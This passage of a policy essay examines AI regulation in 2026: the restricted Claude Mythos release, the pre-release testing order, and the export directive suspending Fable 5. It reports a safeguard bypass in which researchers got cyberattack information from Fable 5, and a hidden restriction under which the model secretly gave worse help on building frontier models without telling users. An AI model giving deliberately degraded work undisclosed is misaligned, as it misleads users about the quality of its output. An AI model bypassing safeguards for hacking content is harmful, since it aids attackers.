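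There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for Anthropic's exclusion, which a critic would have to show, among other things, to prove capture. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation, and the Pentagon would have wanted a substitute for Claude whatever OpenAI had done. In this dispute the agency was pressuring the industry, and other developers may now keep quiet about military uses that worry them. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

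The public can read much about Anthropic's negotiations because the company sued and the government had to file its records in open court. OpenAI has published only parts of its agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the limits in it would hold.

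## April 2026: the restricted release of Claude Mythos and the charge of artificial scarcity

Five weeks after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public, and offered it to selected organisations instead. Critics on the left and the right saw this as artificial scarcity, a shortage that a seller creates for its own gain by withholding what it could supply. Some pointed out that OpenAI had done something similar seven years earlier, with some of the same people involved.

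### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue almost any opening with a page of passable prose. AI researchers usually published their trained models, but OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

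Many academics complained that OpenAI had no reason to keep GPT-2 to itself except to generate media hype, according to Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. The researcher Matt Gardner objected that journalists had seen the results early under an embargo while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. Howard was undecided. He estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, so withholding it would give people some time to prepare but would not stop a foreign government that wanted to spread propaganda.

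He was right that others could copy GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no sign that any had done so.

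People did later use stronger models for spam and propaganda. Jack Clark, who had helped write the 2019 announcement, wrote five years later in an essay quoted by Willison (2024, *GPT-2 five years later*) that one can have the right idea about the future and still get the timing wrong. By then, training a similar model cost about $20. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI now says that it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, who also helped write the announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025).

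OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so withholding GPT-2 could not have raised a price. Attention may still have been valuable to OpenAI, because it set up a for-profit arm the month after it announced GPT-2, and Microsoft agreed in July to invest $1 billion. But no evidence connects that attention with Microsoft's decision. The episode is a better example of people misjudging when a danger would arrive. Three of those people, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

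### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic would let organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and repair such flaws before models with similar abilities became common.

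Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source software groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

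Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, whom it did not name. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was closely involved in the rollout because large banks planned to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). According to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair summoned bank executives to a private briefing, and British ministers urged business leaders to prepare.

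### The scarcity argument and its proponents

In full, the argument has four steps:

1. A developer warns that its model is dangerous, which tells customers and investors that the model is powerful.
2. It restricts the model, which makes access more valuable.
3. The officials and large firms who get access come to depend on the developer.
4. Governments then adopt rules that favour closed models, which stay under a developer's control, over open-weight ones.

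Most critics make only part of this argument. On the left, *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) endorsed the journalist Brian Phillips's view that the industry has relied from the beginning on overwrought claims about how destructive its products could be. Heidy Khlaaf called the Mythos announcement "a marketing post", in a Guardian interview listed by the AI Now Institute. When Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that many of the industry's critics would agree with him that such warnings make AI companies seem more valuable.

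On the right, the libertarian Mises Wire article *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture* comes closest to making the whole argument. It describes Glasswing as a marketing coup that gave Mythos "an alluring mystique" and invited the government to favour Anthropic, though it concedes that Amodei believes his warnings and that Mythos is a very powerful tool. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the company to a drug maker that designs an approval process too expensive for generic manufacturers. Cuenco (2026), writing in UnHerd, objected that selected organisations would get the model but the public would not.

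Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, belongs to neither camp. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summed up Anthropic's method as "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to the GPT-2 announcement.

These critics disagree about what the fear is supposed to achieve. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that talk of danger helps hold off regulation, which would support the weak-rules thesis. Mises Wire argues that such talk prompts regulators to intervene on the developer's side, which is the barrier thesis.

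### Were the capabilities real?

A warning can attract customers even if it is true, so the charge of hype depends on Anthropic having exaggerated. Britain's AI Security Institute, the counterpart of CAISI, ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

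In June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review separates two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

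The gain in finding flaws is less clear. 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was paying for a very large search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic displayed, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in millions of lines of code. The weakest result came from curl, widely used internet software that other AI tools had already checked. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools.

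Khlaaf complained in April that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security software, and that the restriction kept independent experts from checking its claims. These were fair criticisms of the announcement. The evidence since then supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws but leaves its claim about finding them in doubt. That is still far more evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* draws the same contrast.

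Marcus also points out that Anthropic's valuation rose after the announcement. Investors would have reason to pay more for a company with a much better model even if the model frightened no one, so the rise cannot show that fear caused it.

### When withholding a product pays

Restricting a product costs its seller money, at least at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could make a profit of $100 million a month by selling a new model to everyone, or $20 million a month by selling it only to selected customers. If it restricts the model for two months, it gives up

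2 × ($100 million − $20 million) = $160 million

In return, the model's reputation might bring in extra profit during the year after its general release. But customers might buy a rival's model while they wait and then stay with the rival. The percentages in this table are shares of the $1.2 billion the developer would otherwise earn that year.

| Invented example | No close substitute | Close substitute |
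|---|---|---|
| Profit given up during the restriction | −$160 million | −$160 million |
| Later gain from reputation | +$180 million (15%) | +$60 million (5%) |
| Later loss of customers to the rival | 0 | −$120 million (10%) |
| Net result | +$20 million | −$220 million |

Even with no rival, the developer comes out ahead only if the restriction raises its later profit by more than 13%. If a chip shortage meant the developer could serve so few extra customers that general release would earn only $25 million a month, the restriction would cost just $10 million, and a little publicity could make up for it. But the scarcity would then be mostly real, since the developer would be withholding little that it could supply.

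Anthropic's situation fell between the two columns. Mythos had a lead in exploiting software flaws, but customers who wanted help with ordinary programming or writing had several alternatives. Some were Anthropic's own Opus models, so the company could keep many of its customers while they waited. Glasswing's free credits were an expensive way to profit from a shortage, although they cost Anthropic less than their face value and may have won it customers who would pay later.

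Its main rival's releases also limited how long any shortage could last.

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | Research partners only, then everyone from November |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | Available by early June 2026 | General |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | General, with safeguards |
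| GPT-5.6 | Planned soon after the suspension of Fable 5 | A small group of business customers at first |

Sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many tests and had caused no disaster, so Anthropic did not need to hold Mythos back. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version that Glasswing participants received was clearly better than GPT-5.5. Still, GPT-5.5 was a good enough substitute for most buyers to make a long restriction costly. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes a report in The Verge that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, so those limits do not show that OpenAI was copying a profitable tactic.

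### Patches, computing power and liability

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because defenders needed time. Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing the details. Howard had compared restricting a model's release to this practice in 2019. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that restricting Mythos "sounds necessary to me", in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison 2026). The surge in reported flaws suggests that participants did use the time.

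Only 63 days later, when many flaws must still have been unrepaired, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a newer model, Mythos 5, with safeguards against requests about hacking and biology. Marcus took the release as evidence that the danger had been a pretence. However, it followed Anthropic's stated plan. The company had said in April that it hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It is less clear that the safeguards were good enough, since the government suspended access to both models within days over a reported way around them.

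A lapse in Anthropic's security is more awkward for the company. Bloomberg reported that outsiders gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, apparently by guessing its web address. A company that believed the model could endanger the world's software should have protected it better, but the lapse doesn't prove that the belief was insincere, since people are often careless with things they think are dangerous.

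A shortage of computing power would also explain the restriction. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes demand for computing as exceeding supply across the industry, and the price of Mythos suggests that it was expensive to run. But a seller can also charge a high price because it has made a product scarce. Deciding between a real shortage and an artificial one would require knowing how much computing capacity Anthropic could have spared in April. The shortage and safety explanations are compatible, because a company short of chips would find it easier to act on a safety concern.

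Legal liability explains less of the decision to restrict the release. Victims of an attack carried out with Mythos might have sued Anthropic, but the company did not give liability as a reason, and the fines under California's SB 53 are too small to have mattered much. Anthropic would probably have worried more about the damage to its reputation.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought the cautious rollout was justified, but also that Anthropic's safety decisions help its business remarkably often. His best example is a restriction on Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at helping people build frontier language models, and would not tell users when it did so. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack proper safeguards, but its terms of service already banned customers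 from using Claude to build competing models.

Stigler's question about the oil quotas applies here. A visible refusal would have served the safety purpose almost as well, without selling customers deliberately worse work. A hidden restriction is harder for a rival to evade, but honest researchers can't tell whether their own idea or the model has failed. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic agreed to notify users whenever the restriction applied, after an outcry from developers. The hidden restriction is the clearest case in this episode of Anthropic going further in its commercial interest than its safety argument required, although no public rule was involved.

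### Did officials and large firms become dependent?

Glasswing gave Anthropic a working relationship with major banks, technology companies and, indirectly, the officials responsible for them. This gave the company access, but they would depend on Anthropic only if they could not easily stop using its models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, and Palo Alto Networks praised OpenAI's models as well as Mythos for finding flaws. The NSA, which had reportedly begun using Mythos by then, may have had fewer alternatives for the hardest work. Even so, the government was willing to suspend Anthropic's best models in June, which suggests that officials could do without them.

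In October 2026 Anthropic also widened access by letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer safeguards blocking their work. This makes the models less scarce, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and a small security firm may have to ask permission from a company whose products compete with its own. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that ever-tighter restrictions could concentrate control of AI. That concern does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes how a voluntary restriction can lead officials to want a general rule, because they think restricted access serves national security.

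### Did the rules favour closed models?

Mythos helped change federal policy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* calls it the true catalyst for the later executive order on pre-release testing, but also mentions Sacks's departure from the White House and growing public concern about AI in both parties. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* offers a simpler explanation, that officials changed their minds about the danger after seeing more capable models. If so, Anthropic influenced policy mainly by supplying evidence.

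The final step of the scarcity argument requires rules that burden open-weight models, and by early December 2026 Washington had not adopted any because of Mythos. In July, Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a public letter supporting open models. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban, described less capable open models as "a public good", and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese ones would do little to hinder hostile governments. He still wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including chip exports, and such controls could later limit the strongest open models. Anthropic's position therefore gives the barrier thesis some support, but the company's two largest closed-model rivals publicly backed open models.

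Sacks continued to make the charge after he left the White House. In August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Clark himself had warned in his retrospective on GPT-2, excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, that proposals based on risk tend to give regulators a great deal of power, which governments seldom give up.

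The immediate consequences for Anthropic were bad. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, argues that the company had made itself the easiest developer to single out by doing more than any other to tell Washington why its model was frightening. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggests that it could still benefit if the rushed restrictions lead to a more predictable legal process. But closed models are easier for a government to restrict, since it can order a developer to cut off its customers, while nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Andrew Ng, in *Open platforms beat power plays*, argues that the restrictions imposed by Anthropic and the government were giving businesses and other countries a reason to seek AI that no one else could switch off.

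## May to August 2026: the order on pre-release testing and the directive against Anthropic's models

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 alarmed parts of the Trump administration, which had spent 15 months removing rules on AI. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Officials also considered requiring developers to share models with the government before release. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas. By May the administration had drafted an executive order that placed no requirements on developers, but Trump considered it too strict to sign.

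### The signing that Trump called off

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). He added that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

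Those events are publicly documented, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. The draft matches the order Trump later signed almost word for word, so there is little reason to doubt that it is genuine.

The account of who changed Trump's mind comes from unnamed sources. Several outlets reported that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, raised objections with Trump. The reports differ on whether he did so on Wednesday night or Thursday morning. Sacks reportedly argued that developers were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system would eventually become compulsory.

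The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. Axios reported that both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and The Washington Post reported that their calls helped convince him not to sign. Musk denied this, writing that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. The denials are compatible with Axios's timing, because Trump could have decided on Thursday morning and then taken the calls. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* describes another route, in which Musk and others appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

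Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation". Politico reported another possible reason, that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

The industry was divided over the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the voluntary reviews. Some of Trump's allies wanted stricter rules, and Steve Bannon and over 60 other conservatives had just urged him to make testing mandatory. Musk's xAI had agreed to voluntary tests by CAISI earlier that month, so the order would have added little to what the company had already agreed to do.

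### The draft and the signed order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from the leaked draft in only two important ways.

| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
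| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing | The section authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Same |
| Tests and threshold | Classified | Same |
| Commerce Department's part in the design | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

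Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order cut 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed, or 79%. Other objections did not succeed. An industry source had asked Axios why the Treasury, which has little technical expertise in this area, should lead the work on software flaws, but the Treasury kept that role. Sacks's main worry, that a voluntary system would become compulsory, applied as much to the signed order as to the draft.

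Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) cites the ban on licensing and the shorter window as signs of an approach that favoured industry. But the ban was already in the draft, so it was not a concession to the people who stopped the signing. It also had little legal effect because, as Just Security points out, the administration could not have created a licensing requirement without a law authorising it, and the order invoked none.

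The ban is also narrowly worded. It begins "Nothing in this section", so the government can still restrict a model under another law. A later clause preserves every power that departments already had, including one that the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### How the voluntary review is meant to work

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to design the system. Under the order it works like this:

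1. Agencies build classified tests of how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. The NSA director decides, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early and strengthen their defences.
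5. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury helps to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. Under the draft, they could have had it from 3 July. The public release could come weeks later in either case, and no step gives the government the power to stop it.

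A 90-day review would have strained the testers as well as the developers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models in the queue at once with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review. This is a reasonable argument for shortening the review, independent of industry pressure, though officials could also have hired more testers.

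Trump's order covers only hacking. It would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws. Biden's 2023 order asked for test results on both dangers and made reporting compulsory. But Trump's order offers officials access to the model itself, which is more useful than a report about it. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers stayed out or officials drew the criteria too narrowly, and that the order provided no new funding.

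The order's plan for trusted partners resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. In that sense the leading developers supplied the template for federal policy, although the government now had a say in who got access. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) told developers that joining early could let them help shape the network of partners and build credibility with security agencies.

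Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, in which he told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The same agencies then had instructions both to examine the models and to use more of them, as they had under Biden in 2024.

### Who won the argument over the order?

CSIS analysts thought the delay and the softer terms affirmed the view that technology executives have "an astonishing sway" over the White House. They concluded that "accelerationists", who want AI to develop fast and with few rules, were still in charge. They doubted that the order would change what developers did, since the largest already had testing agreements with CAISI.

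Others read the same text as a defeat for Sacks. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the 30 days a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". A commentary quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls the order a fairly major win for officials concerned with safety, but considers it a mistake because it would provide the machinery for licensing.

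Cooksey is closer to the truth about the 12-day delay, which changed little. CSIS has the better case over the whole spring, because the administration made its largest retreat before anyone leaked a draft, when it dropped the idea of compulsory sharing and Hassett's idea of licensing. That retreat fits the weak-rules thesis, but it is also the least documented part of the episode, so outsiders can't tell how much the industry's resistance mattered and how much officials already agreed with the industry.

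The evidence is more complete for the cut from 90 days to 30. Companies asked for a shorter window, someone with access to Trump objected, and the window shrank. Developers who take part can release a model up to 60 days sooner. Whether the public lost depends on whether 30 days is enough to find the worst dangers, and no published test can show that. A president who disliked regulation might have shortened the window even without any calls.

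### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

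On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. Sacks said publicly that the administration told Anthropic on 12 June to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and wrote that "Dario refused" (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic's statement that evening did not mention such a request.

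At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or the related but more capable Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to Fortune (2026). Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

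Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern in detail. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the response wildly disproportionate and said that defenders work exactly this way (The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*). Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and one blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in an interview for Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

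Anthropic's description is more specific than anything officials have published, and Moussouris signed hers. But Anthropic chose her to do the review, and the government may have known something it could not disclose. Outsiders would need Amazon's report to settle the matter.

### Why Amazon's warning is hard to read as sabotage

Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud and was a launch partner in Glasswing, so the shutdown hurt it too. It also builds its own models. There is no evidence that Jassy asked officials to block Fable 5, rather than just telling them about a flaw.

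Jassy may not have started the conversation with the government. Politico quoted an unnamed source as saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, though Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) found it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on request. An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire only that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel". Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters source in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

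### The legal basis

Lutnick used the "is informed" procedure, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that the procedure covered this case.

One of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The letter cut off nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, including civilians in countries not on the list, such as Britain. The letter included no explanation of what military intelligence had to do with these civilians.

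It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but a person who types a question into Claude gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply would be that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself had complained Chinese companies were doing. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Biden's diffusion rule, which controlled model parameters, might have offered a better legal basis, but Trump's officials had rescinded it.

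A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", after what he called significant progress in talks (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June he wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, ending controls that had lasted 18 days. Both models were available again the next day.

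In return, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. GovCon Wire reports that the company made four commitments to the government, the first of which concerned access to models before release. The order had made such access voluntary less than a month earlier.

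The government treated OpenAI less harshly than Anthropic but still intervened in its launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI launched the model for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Officials approved a general release about 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

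The left-leaning think tank argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). An administration official more or less confirmed it, telling Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). This arrangement lets the government withdraw a model, but it lacks the published safety standards, the independent audits and the agency created by Congress that Altman's 2023 licensing proposal included.

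### The August framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for voluntary reviews on time, but it did not publish the framework. The order had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, and many people had expected to see it. An official told Axios that the White House would not share information with everyone merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

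Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even they had not seen the final details before a briefing on 4 August. Microsoft and Nvidia also attended the briefing, but the White House did not say which companies had joined. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, so a developer without an invitation could not read the terms it might want to accept. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether a company that joined could still show a model to other governments.

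Keeping the threshold secret is defensible, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below it, and the questions might help an attacker. But publishing the rules on who may join, how the government chooses trusted partners and how long it may keep a model would pose little security risk. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the reasoning behind any evaluation.

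Smaller developers complained as well. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start. This supports the barrier thesis more than most of the state laws did, because three leading developers commented on terms that their smaller rivals could not read. But a developer whose model falls below the threshold has nothing to submit, and no record shows that the three asked for secrecy. The secrecy fits the security-alliance thesis better, because Congress and the public cannot check a bargain between agencies and developers without knowing its terms, regardless of who wanted them kept secret.

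### What the two decisions say about industry's power

The directive would refute the weak-rules thesis if the thesis meant that developers controlled the White House. Despite Anthropic's objections, the government took a leading product away from hundreds of millions of people on three days' acquaintance and a few hours' notice. CSIS's judgment that opponents of regulation still prevailed holds for the text of the order, but CSIS did not foresee how much the government could do to a developer without regulation.

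These events do not refute the critics' usual claim that the industry blocks binding rules, because Lutnick's letter bound only one company, for 18 days, and set no standard for others. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. Trump signed the order a week later, but its framework did not yet exist in June. By resisting a settled procedure, Sacks and the executives who agreed with him helped leave developers exposed to ad hoc decisions.

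The government's reason for choosing Anthropic is less clear. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the Fable release, which sounds like a grievance as much as a security finding. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* could not determine whether the motive was safety or a wish to crush a company the administration disliked. But officials acted on a report from one of Anthropic's own investors, lifted the controls once they had an agreement, and held back OpenAI's next model too, all of which counts against the second explanation. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

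Anthropic had called for the government to have a similar power. Its statement on the night of the shutdown repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Critics who think Anthropic wanted regulation to protect it from competitors have to explain why the government first used such a power against Anthropic itself.

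## 2023 to 2026: spending on lobbying and elections

Anthropic spent a company record of nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the quarter when Lutnick's directive took its best models off the market. Meta spent three times as much. Developers and their investors put far more into the 2026 elections, and some of that money funded opposite sides of the same race. Spending alone can't show that the industry has bought its policies, though critics often treat it as proof.

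### What lobbying reports leave out

Federal law requires an organisation that employs lobbyists to file a report every quarter. The organisation gives its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and any senior government jobs those lobbyists used to hold. It doesn't have to say whether it supported a bill or name the officials it met.

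Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much lobbying disclosures can miss. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed military procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policy among its subjects, but named only the House, the Senate and the White House as bodies its lobbyists had contacted. Yet Amodei met Hegseth that quarter and negotiated with Emil Michael, both Pentagon officials. These contacts were probably left out because the form covers only registered lobbyists, and employees who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying, as chief executives usually do, don't have to register. For the same reason, companies would not have to report Jensen Huang's meeting with Trump before the H20 decision, or a phone call from Musk or Zuckerberg about the order on pre-release testing.

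The law also exempts testimony to Congress and replies to a published government request for comments. Altman's 2023 appeal for licensing and the proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic sent the White House in March 2025 therefore did not count as lobbying contacts, although they are among the clearest public statements of what each company wanted. The reports also omit grants to think tanks and most advertising. States run their own disclosure systems. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) told California's secretary of state that it was sponsoring a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

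### Spending by company

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars, with Nvidia and Meta from 2025 for scale.

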